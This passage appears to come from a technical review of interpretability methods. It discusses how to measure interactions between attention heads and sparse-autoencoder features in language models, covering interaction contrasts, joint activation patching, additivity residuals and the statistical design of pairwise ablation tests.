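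S-Inhibition heads and Induction heads, which do different jobs, fed into Name Mover heads through AND gates. Several Induction heads, which do the same job, fed into one S-Inhibition head through an OR gate.

### Measured interactions between heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured such interactions on 1,000 pairs of prompts from the indirect-object task. The corrupted prompt in each pair used three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice. They ablated a head by replacing its output with its output on the corrupted prompt. The cross-interaction of two heads is the loss from ablating both minus the sum of the losses from ablating each alone. As shown earlier, this is the interaction contrast with the opposite sign, so a perfect AND has a cross-interaction of -1. They also measured how one head interacts with the rest of the model, but that quantity has the same sign as the interaction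 contrast, so anyone comparing results needs to check which quantity each one uses.

| Pair | Cross-interaction | Interaction contrast | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head 5.5 and S-Inhibition head 8.6 | -0.503 | 0.503 | Chain |
| Name Movers and backup head 10.2 | 0.260 | -0.260 | Backup |
| S-Inhibition head 8.6 and Negative Name Mover 10.7 | 0.630 | -0.630 | Harm that depends on another head |

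The first number in a head's name is its layer and the second is its position in that layer.

Pairing each of the four S-Inhibition heads with each of the nine heads that help to detect the repeated name gives 36 pairs. All 36 had negative cross-interactions, from -0.004 to -0.503, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. In the notation used here, these are positive contrasts, which both an AND and a chain predict. The S-Inhibition heads' outputs could change when an earlier head was ablated, and Wang and colleagues had already used path patching to show that S-Inhibition heads receive their information from these earlier heads, so a chain is the better explanation.

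The strongest pair was only partly a chain. Ablating head 5.5 lowered the logit difference by 1.08 when head 8.6 was intact, but by only 0.58 when head 8.6 was already ablated. If head 5.5 worked entirely through head 8.6, the second figure would have been zero. The rest of its effect probably passes through other heads, including the other S-Inhibition heads.

The strongest Name Mover, head 9.9, showed the usual sign of redundancy. Restoring it in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, while ablating it in a clean run lowered the difference by only 0.29. The backup heads were less uniform than their name suggests. Four of the eight behave like Name Movers, which made them seem the likeliest replacements, yet three of these four had almost the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were present.

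Other backup heads changed more. Head 10.2's contribution rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after the Name Movers were ablated. Head 11.2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. A head's interaction with the model as a whole did not predict which heads would respond, so researchers have to ablate the Name Movers and then measure the other heads.

The Negative Name Movers show that the sign of an interaction is not enough to tell a dependence from a backup. Head 10.7 lowered the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model, but by only 0.62 without S-Inhibition head 8.6. Its effect therefore depends partly on head 8.6, perhaps because S-Inhibition steers it towards "Mary" as well. The contrast is still negative, like that of an OR or a backup, because the effect that requires both heads is a reduction in the readout. All eight pairs of an S-Inhibition head and a Negative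 Name Mover had a negative contrast.

Whole groups of heads can also reverse their effect when other heads are ablated. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raised the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but pushed it towards the wrong name by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated.

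The same method revealed an overlap between two MLP layers in the Greater-Than task. In this task, a correct completion of "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" is a two-digit ending greater than 32. The readout is the average logit of the valid endings minus the average logit of the others. Ablating the layer 1 MLP lowered the readout by 0.374, and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517. If these effects were additive, ablating both would have lowered it by 0.891, but it fell by 1.107. Each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other, so testing them separately understates their joint importance.

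Earlier work described the early MLPs mostly as a chain. Layer 0's interactions with layers 1, 2 and 3 fit that description, as does the small interaction between layers 1 and 3. But layer 2 overlaps with layers 1 and 3, so one small group of components can contain both chains and backups.

### What patching one site at a time can miss

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain the problem with chains more generally. Summarise the outputs of two sites by the numbers a and b, and suppose the network computes b = ma + c. If the researcher patches A, b follows this formula. If the researcher patches B, a keeps its original value a₀. The following product is therefore zero in every run that patches only one site:

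(a - a₀)(b - ma - c)

The second factor is zero in the first kind of run and the first factor is zero in the second kind, so the product is zero in both. Adding any multiple of this product to a proposed mechanism therefore doesn't change the mechanism's predictions for single-site patching.

This is exactly how a chain hides an AND. Let a₀ = 1 and b = a, and start with the chain Y = b. Adding the product gives

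Y = b + (a - 1)(b - a) = ab + a(1 - a)

When a is 0 or 1, the last term is zero and Y = ab, so the chain has become an AND even though every single-site result is the same.

Single-site patching leaves more undetermined as the number of sites grows. If the possible mechanisms are all polynomials up to cubic terms, and each site affects later ones linearly, it leaves 30.0% of the dimensions of this set of mechanisms undetermined for two sites and 71.4% for five. Nonlinear connections between sites can prevent terms from being completely hidden. A softmax connection, for example, does this for every polynomial term in the idealised two-site case.

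In trained networks, the practical problem with single-site patching is weak evidence. Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 runs on GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. No cubic mechanism was completely invisible to single-site patching, but in 171 of the runs, the interaction term predicted from the connection between the sites was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both sites together.

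On the indirect-object task, Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic formula to single-site data and used it to predict the interaction under joint patching. The formula's median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting no interaction, so it could not replace the missing joint-patching runs.

### The four-point test with the downstream head fixed

Kadu and colleagues then measured the interaction directly, using an S-Inhibition head as A and a Name Mover as B. Let u and v be replacement outputs for the two heads, taken from other prompts, and let 0 mean that a head keeps its clean output. Their transport contrast is

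T = Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0) - Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

T has the same form as the interaction contrast, but the experiment sets the Name Mover's output in every run. If T is zero, replacing the Name Mover's output has the same effect before and after the change to the S-Inhibition head. Two of the four readouts, Y(u, 0) and Y(u, v), need runs that single-site patching normally omits. The first changes A while clamping B, and the second changes both.

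The main experiment tested 12 pairs of heads on three prompts, with 256 combinations of replacement outputs for each pair and prompt. In the median case, the root-mean-square size of T was 0.0071 logits, or 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. Some individual combinations departed further, and the largest departure within each case had a median of 17.4% of the typical effect.

A preregistered replication used 24 new prompts, three from each of eight sentence templates. The interaction counted as small if the median departure was below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's measured effects. All eight templates met both criteria. Both limits were fairly generous, since the first was more than ten times the original median and the second corresponds to roughly 6% of the typical effect.

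The comparison with control heads is unresolved. As controls, Kadu and colleagues paired the Name Movers with four early heads that have no known role in the task. Most of the control contrasts were too close to rounding error for the registered comparison. Only 111 of 268 exceeded ten times the error, compared with all 281 for the S-Inhibition pairs. The controls also came from much earlier layers, so even a clear difference could have been due to depth. The team therefore still calls the overall result exploratory.

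### Why near-additivity can coexist with strong dependence

S-Inhibition heads matter mainly because they change where the Name Movers attend, which changes what the Name Movers write. Forcing the Name Mover output blocks this effect, so the four-point test then measures only how later computation combines the S-Inhibition and Name Mover outputs.

As an invented example, suppose an S-Inhibition head directly adds 0.1 to the logit difference. A Name Mover adds 2.0 when the S-Inhibition head is working and 0.5 when it is not. The readout is just the sum of their contributions.

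| Run | Name Mover free to respond | Name Mover forced |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads on | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| S-Inhibition off | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Name Mover off | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both off | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 1.5 | 0 |

The Name Mover depends heavily on the S-Inhibition head, but the model adds their outputs. So Wang and colleagues' finding that S-Inhibition steers the Name Movers is compatible with Kadu and colleagues' small contrast.

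Both columns are worth measuring for two candidate parts. If the contrast disappears when the researcher forces B, that suggests a chain. If it remains, that suggests later computation combines A and B. The researcher must leave the unit that might combine them free to respond, because forcing its output would also remove the contrast, even if the unit computed a perfect AND.

### From heads to features

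The arithmetic applies to any two sites, so a researcher can force the SAE latent directions for "French" and "legal" in the same way as the outputs of two heads. If both edits are at the same layer, editing one feature cannot change the other at that layer. Even if "French" helped produce "legal" earlier, removing "French" at that layer leaves the "legal" direction in place.

Clamping either feature at one layer may not be enough, because later layers can write it again. A head writes its output at one layer, but a feature can persist in the residual stream while several components add to it. For example, if the researcher clamps "legal" at layer 8, layer 9 may recompute it from "French". The researcher should measure the feature again at later layers and clamp it there too if necessary.

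An SAE can also create an apparent backup by splitting one feature among several latents. If two latents share the "French" feature, ablating one leaves the other active, so the output may barely change even though the model has no separate backup for French. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) allows for such splitting when comparing SAEs trained from different random starting points, by testing combinations of up to eight latents in one SAE, as well as single latents, as replacements for a latent in the other. The paper suggests a practical remedy, which is to find the group of latents that reproduces the feature's full contribution and ablate the whole group at once.

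The size of the interaction in Kadu and colleagues' experiment is unlikely to carry over to features at layer 5. Their Name Movers sit in layers 9 and 10, counting from 0, of a 12-layer model, so little computation remains before the output. Features at layer 5 pass through many more MLPs and attention layers that could combine them. A head's output can also contain several features, and two heads may have nearly additive effects on one logit difference even if particular features in their outputs interact.

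Researchers also don't know how often backups respond to the loss of a single feature. *The Hydra Effect* left open whether its result for attention layers also holds for features. Until researchers know more, a small effect from ablating one latent is weak evidence that the model does not need the corresponding feature.

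## What experiments on SAE features have found

A search of work published up to December 2026 found no experiment that takes a named composite latent, such as one for French legal text, and switches its component features on and off separately and together. The search may have missed one. The closest experiments measure how latents combine in general, or ablate latents in pairs without testing whether another latent represents their conjunction. They give some idea of how much interaction to expect, and their weaknesses can help in designing a direct test.

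### How well single effects predict joint effects

The most thorough of these studies is *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, in which Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed many combinations of latents from the same activation. For each prompt, they took the 16 latents that fired most strongly at one layer and token. They kept each latent with 50% probability and subtracted the contributions of the others, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, including the SAE's reconstruction error. They did this for 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets and recorded the readout, usually a logit difference, each time.

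They used 256 of these subsets to fit an additive formula, with one number for each latent and a constant, and the other 128 to test it. Their additivity residual is the share of the variation in the readout that the best additive formula leaves unexplained:

SAR₁ = mean squared error of the best additive formula / variance of the readout

It is 0 if the effects of the latents add, and 1 if single effects explain nothing. Ma and colleagues prove that the residual is made up entirely of interactions. The part that comes from pairs is

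(sum of the squared average contrasts of all pairs) / (16 × variance of the readout)

A pair's average contrast is its interaction contrast averaged over the on/off states of the other 14 latents. The 16 in the formula comes from the 50% sampling, not from the number of latents. Interactions among three or more latents make up the rest of the residual.

The main experiments tested six behaviours in each of Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. The behaviours included copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject and recalling a fact. At one fairly late layer in each model, the median residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so single effects explained at least about 92% of the variation in a typical prompt.

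Residuals were usually larger at earlier layers, where more computation remains. For factual recall in Mistral-7B, the median residual was 0.27 at layer 8 and 0.055 at layer 24. Pairs also accounted for less of the residual at earlier layers, with about 34% at layer 8 and 76% at layer 24 in the same model's version of the Mary and John task. An early-layer test that varies only two parts is therefore more likely to miss a dependence on a third.

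Adding a term for each of the 120 pairs of latents improved the predictions in all 18 settings. Average rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual readouts on the held-out subsets, rose from 0.9782 with single effects to 0.9959 with pairs added. A set of 120 randomly chosen three-latent terms did worse than the pairs in every setting, so the improvement did not come merely from having more terms to fit.

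### The comparison with rotated coordinates

To test whether any way of dividing up the activation would give similarly low residuals, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random blends of them, which they call rotated coordinates. The blends had the same total and spanned the same space. The SAE's own latents had a lower median residual in all 18 settings. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median was 0.0218 with the latents and 0.1196 with the blends. The gap was sometimes tiny, as in Mistral-7B's number comparisons, where the medians were 0.0646 and 0.0656.

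The blends also produce more unusual activations, which may explain some of the gap. Keeping half of the original contributions leaves each latent at either full strength or zero, while keeping half of the blends typically leaves about a third of the latents with a negative strength or more than their original strength. Later layers may respond unusually to such activations.

Even if the whole gap is due to the SAE, some latents could still be composites. Suppose one latent is a merged sum of French and legal, and the model simply adds the effects of its features. Removing that latent removes both parts, but its effect still adds to the effects of the other latents, so the residual is zero even though the latent is a composite.

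### An AND and an OR with the same residual

The residual cannot identify an AND because it squares the interactions, which discards their sign. With only two latents and all four outcomes equally common, the best additive formulas are:

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Best additive formula | -¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¾ |
| Error | ¼ | -¼ | -¼ | ¼ |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
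| Best additive formula | ¼ | ¾ | ¾ | 1¼ |
| Error | -¼ | ¼ | ¼ | -¼ |

Every error is ¼ in size, so both rules have a mean squared error of 1/16. Dividing this by the variance, which is 3/16 for both, gives a residual of 1/3. The earlier invented models of French legal text, one conjunctive and one OR-like, also have equal residuals, at 0.27.

A small residual doesn't rule out an AND either. Suppose 14 of the 16 latents each add 1 to the readout, and the other two together add 1 only when both are present. The additive latents contribute 14 × ¼ = 3.5 to the variance and the AND contributes 3/16. The residual is (1/16) / 3.69, or about 0.017, which is near the bottom of the range Ma and colleagues measured. Any of their settings could easily contain a perfect AND between two latents.

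The choice of latents also limits what the study can show about composites. Ma and colleagues chose latents by how strongly they fired, so the ones chosen for a French contract might not include "French" and "legal". The pooled latents for the parts may not fire there either, since Bolik and colleagues found that many of a noun's latents disappeared when the noun followed an adjective. All 16 contributions also come from one layer, so removing "French" and "legal" does not remove any conjunction the model has already computed.

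The fitted formulas provide more information than the residual because each pair's coefficient estimates that pair's average interaction contrast, including its sign. A researcher who suspected a conjunction could add its component features to the 16 latents, repeat the procedure and check that pair's coefficient.

### Steering on exam questions

Single effects predicted much less when Ma and colleagues steered a model instead of removing latents. They took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each from an SAE latent at a different layer between 12 and 30. They added random combinations of these directions while the model answered 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and measured the share it answered correctly. Across 1,024 combinations, half of them held out for testing, single effects gave a rank fidelity of 0.5874 and a residual of 0.64. Pairs raised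 rank fidelity to 0.7790, but the residual was still 0.39.

The two experiments differ in several respects, so they do not show that steering directions combine in complicated ways while latents already present in the text do not. One removes contributions at a single layer, and the other adds directions at 16 layers, so each addition changes the activation that later additions act on. The readouts also differ. Accuracy changes only when a shift in the logits changes the top answer, so effects that add in the logits can combine non-additively in accuracy. Recording the average logit of the right answer, relative to the other options, would show how much of the difference in results comes from the change in readout.

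The results for single subjects suggest that noise is also a problem. Each of the 14 subjects had only 100 questions, and adding pairs lowered rank fidelity in four of them, including law, where it fell from 0.51 to 0.42.

### Formality and emotion

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, comes closer to testing a named combination. He trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second component to predict the SAE's reconstruction error from its latents' activity. This component has a linear part and a part built from products of pairs of latents. A second SAE, with 7,500 latents, split the component's internal activity into what Claflin calls integration features.

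The texts were formal or informal and either emotional or neutral, in a two-by-two design. Of the 7,500 integration features, number 4022 differed most between the four kinds of text. Claflin clamped it to several multiples between -4 and 4 and measured how the logits changed for four lists of three words. For instance, "therefore" was on the formal, neutral list and "devastated" was on the formal, emotional one. Formality and emotion interacted (F = 5.06, p = 0.027) in an analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain.

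This interaction means that clamping one feature affected the four word lists in a pattern that separate effects of formality and emotion do not explain. A feature that is not a conjunction could produce such a pattern if it affected one list more than the others. An AND test looks for a different interaction, one that appears when the component features are switched on and off inside the model. This experiment used formality and emotion only as categories of output words.

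Each list has only three words, so one unusual list can produce the interaction. In Claflin's plot, the interaction comes from the list of casual, emotional words ("totally", "literally" and "absolutely"), which moves in the opposite direction from the others. All three words are intensifiers and none names an emotion, so a feature that acts on intensifiers would produce the same statistic.

Picking the most sensitive of 7,500 features need not be a problem, because the p-value for the chosen feature's sensitivity to the four kinds of text was 2.85 × 10⁻⁹, which is still only about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ after multiplying by 7,500. The behavioural result is much more fragile. Its p-value of 0.027 would fail a standard correction for even two tests, and Claflin reports tests at several clamp values without giving the sample size or the degrees of freedom.

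The interaction also appears when the feature is clamped to zero (p = 0.0257). The p-value is about the same as at -4 (0.0273) and lower than at 4 (0.0397). Clamping to zero is still an intervention, since it removes whatever the feature was contributing. But if the feature's strength causes the interaction, the interaction should change with that strength. Claflin reports a smaller effect at zero than at -4 or 4, which is some evidence that it does. Testing the difference between clamp values directly would be more convincing, because anything common to all the clamped runs would cancel out.

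Claflin ran two controls. Clamping the linear part produced no interaction, and neither did clamping feature 1113, which had not distinguished the four kinds of text (p above 0.18 at every clamp value). These controls make a general artefact of clamping less likely. But they don't show that feature 4022 differs from feature 1113, because one result can be significant and another not even when the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

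Claflin also identified one latent for emotion and one for formality in the first SAE. To turn this experiment into a four-outcome test, one could switch those two latents on and off in the model and record feature 4022 and the output each time.

### Ablating latents in pairs and threes

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) jointly ablated SAE latents in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. He chose eight groups of three latents, with one each from layers 0, 5 and 11. In seven groups, all three latents related to the same biological process, such as cell division. He ablated the latents in each group singly, in pairs and all together in 200 cells, and measured the change in latents at layer 17.

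For each pair of latents, Kendiukhov divided the effect of ablating both by the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. This ratio averaged about 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples. Of 5,000 measured responses to the triple ablations, 4,703 were subadditive and only seven were superadditive. He concluded that the model is highly redundant and contains no logical gates that need several of these features at once.

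The ratios do not support that conclusion, because the experiment starts from the intact model, where a perfect AND is subadditive too.

| Relationship | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Ratio | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | Unbounded | -1 |

When the effects have the same sign, the interaction share is 1 divided by the ratio, minus 1. A ratio of 0.74 therefore gives a share of 0.35, which lies between a sum and an AND. If the latents were truly redundant, so that either could replace the other, the responses would have been superadditive, but almost none were. Ablating a third latent had a tiny extra effect, which Kendiukhov took as another sign of redundancy. A three-way AND could also explain this, because once two of its parts are gone, removing the third does nothing.

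This doesn't show that the latents are parts of an AND, because a chain would give the same pattern. Chains are likely here, since the groups span three layers and mostly concern a single process. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), a companion paper by Kendiukhov, describes one. Ablating a DNA-damage latent at layer 0 lowered another DNA-damage latent at layer 5 by 3.84 standard deviations, and ablating the layer 5 latent lowered a cell-division latent at layer 17 by 2.66. Clamping the later latents during the ablations would distinguish an AND from a chain.

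*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined latents in GPT-2 that respond to particular names in the Mary and John task. Ablating one of them lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average when the answer was the name it responds to, and had almost no effect on other prompts. With fifteen ablated at once, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly, from which the paper infers that the network has redundant pathways.

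The latents may be redundant, but the model would probably stay correct even if they weren't. If the fifteen latents mostly respond to different names, only one or two of them matter on any given prompt. The logit difference in this task averaged 3.56 in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so a drop of 0.67 would rarely change the answer. Comparing the drop in logit difference after the joint ablation with the sum of the drops from single ablations on the same prompts would have tested for redundancy directly.

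Single ablations can also be misleading. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found in a preliminary check that ablating a single latent rarely changed a behaviour already known to involve it, possibly because other latents carried the same information. The study therefore pushed activations along and against each latent's direction. Koromilas and colleagues added pairs of directions in language models but did not test either direction alone, so an interaction contrast cannot be calculated from their results.

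### Effects that vary between prompts

All of these tests average over prompts or cells, which works best if a latent does much the same thing each time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that such consistency is rare. They studied three types of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They ablated each latent in up to 64 contexts, recorded the change in every logit, and checked whether the changes pointed in the same direction across contexts.

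One study compared pointer-like latents, which are active when the model performs an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying a word, with value-like latents, which relate to a stored fact, such as which country a city is in. Only three of 239 pointer-like latents had a single shared direction of effect. Among the value-like latents with enough data, 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 had one in the three SAE types.

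This makes sense for pointer-like latents, because a latent that helps the model copy a word should make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another. The value-like latents were somewhat more orderly, and between 14% and 36% of them had effects that varied along only a few directions.

The standard is demanding because it considers the whole vocabulary. A latent could raise *pourvoi* relative to *maison* by the same amount in every prompt while its effects on thousands of other words vary. The study therefore gives a reason to check how consistent a chosen readout is, but it doesn't prove that the readout is inconsistent.

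A real AND can look weak on average if its effect varies between prompts. Suppose French and legal each add 0.5 to *pourvoi* in every prompt, and the pair adds a bonus of 2.0 in only one prompt in five, because different legal terms are correct in the others. The average outcomes are 0 with neither feature, 0.5 with either one alone, and 1.4 with both, which gives an interaction share of 0.29. In the prompts where *pourvoi* is the right term, the share is 0.67. A researcher who looked only at the average would report that the two effects mostly add, with a small bonus for the pair.

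One remedy is to choose a suitable legal term for each prompt before running the interventions. Another is to compute the contrast for every logit, which gives one vector per prompt, and apply the method of Hoang and colleagues to these vectors. If the vectors point in a few recurring directions, the pair has a structured effect that a single readout would not show. Averaging the absolute size of the contrast is a poor substitute, because noise alone makes the average positive.

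It might also be possible to avoid unstable latents from the start. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to predict how stable a latent's effects will be across contexts before steering with it.

### Designing a test of many pairs

A researcher who has no particular conjunction in mind may want to screen many pairs. Sixteen latents form 120 pairs, and testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about six false discoveries even if no pair interacted. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it here to about 0.0004. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.00025 for this reason. For a first screening, the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure may be more useful, since it limits the expected share of false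 discoveries among the pairs it selects. With either method, screening a whole dictionary is impractical because an SAE with 65,536 latents has more than two billion pairs, so the researcher needs a shortlist.

The number of prompts needed depends on how much the contrast varies between them. If the contrast averages 0.4 logits with a standard deviation of 1.5, detecting it with 80% probability takes about 110 prompts for one pair, and about 270 with the Bonferroni correction for 120 pairs. These figures assume independent prompts. Fifty variations on one template may provide little more information than one prompt, so it is safer to average within each template first and treat the templates as the sample. Hoang and colleagues guarded against a related problem by requiring each pointer-like latent they selected to be active across at least 90% of the prompt families in a task.

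Measuring the contrast of every pair of 16 latents with the other 14 present takes 137 runs per prompt (one intact run, 16 single ablations and 120 double ablations). Ma and colleagues instead use random subsets, which estimate the contrast averaged over backgrounds in which about half of the other latents are missing. Keeping the other latents present is closer to what the model does on real text, but averaging over random subsets can reveal an interaction that a saturated readout hides in the intact model.

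Random subsets must also outnumber the formula's coefficients by a margin. The formula with pairs has 137 coefficients, and when Ma and colleagues fitted it to 160 subsets, it beat the additive formula in only nine of the 18 settings. It did better in 17 settings with 192 subsets and in all 18 with 224, so a study that stopped at 160 could have concluded that pairs hardly matter.

Selecting the pairs with the largest estimated interactions also tends to overstate those interactions. If none of 120 pairs interacts and each estimate has a standard error of 0.2 logits, the largest estimate will still be around 0.5 logits. Researchers should therefore choose pairs on one set of prompts and measure their contrasts on another. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* does this with replacement latents, choosing them on one set of images and scoring them on another. The held-out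 subsets of Ma and colleagues test whether a formula predicts new combinations on the same prompt, but not whether it works on new prompts.

Good control pairs resemble the pair being tested in everything except the suspected conjunction. When Hoang and colleagues ablated sets of latents together, they compared each set with 20 random sets of the same size and similar activation frequency and strength. Ablating nine latents tied to one labelling task cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating the matched sets left it at 93.6% on average. For an interaction test, the control pairs should also have similar single-ablation effects, because any nonlinearity in the model produces a larger contrast when the separate effects are larger. Doubling one component feature alone is another useful control, because it detects thresholds that respond to any large total.

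It also helps to set several predictions in advance and require all of them to hold. The study of linguistic violations did this for latents that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences. Ablating them had to affect the model's preferences on ungrammatical sentences, leave its preferences on grammatical ones stable, and have a larger effect on the ungrammatical ones. To test a latent for French AND legal, the researcher might require a positive contrast on French legal terms, almost none on ordinary French words or English legal terms, and a larger contrast than nearly all control pairs.
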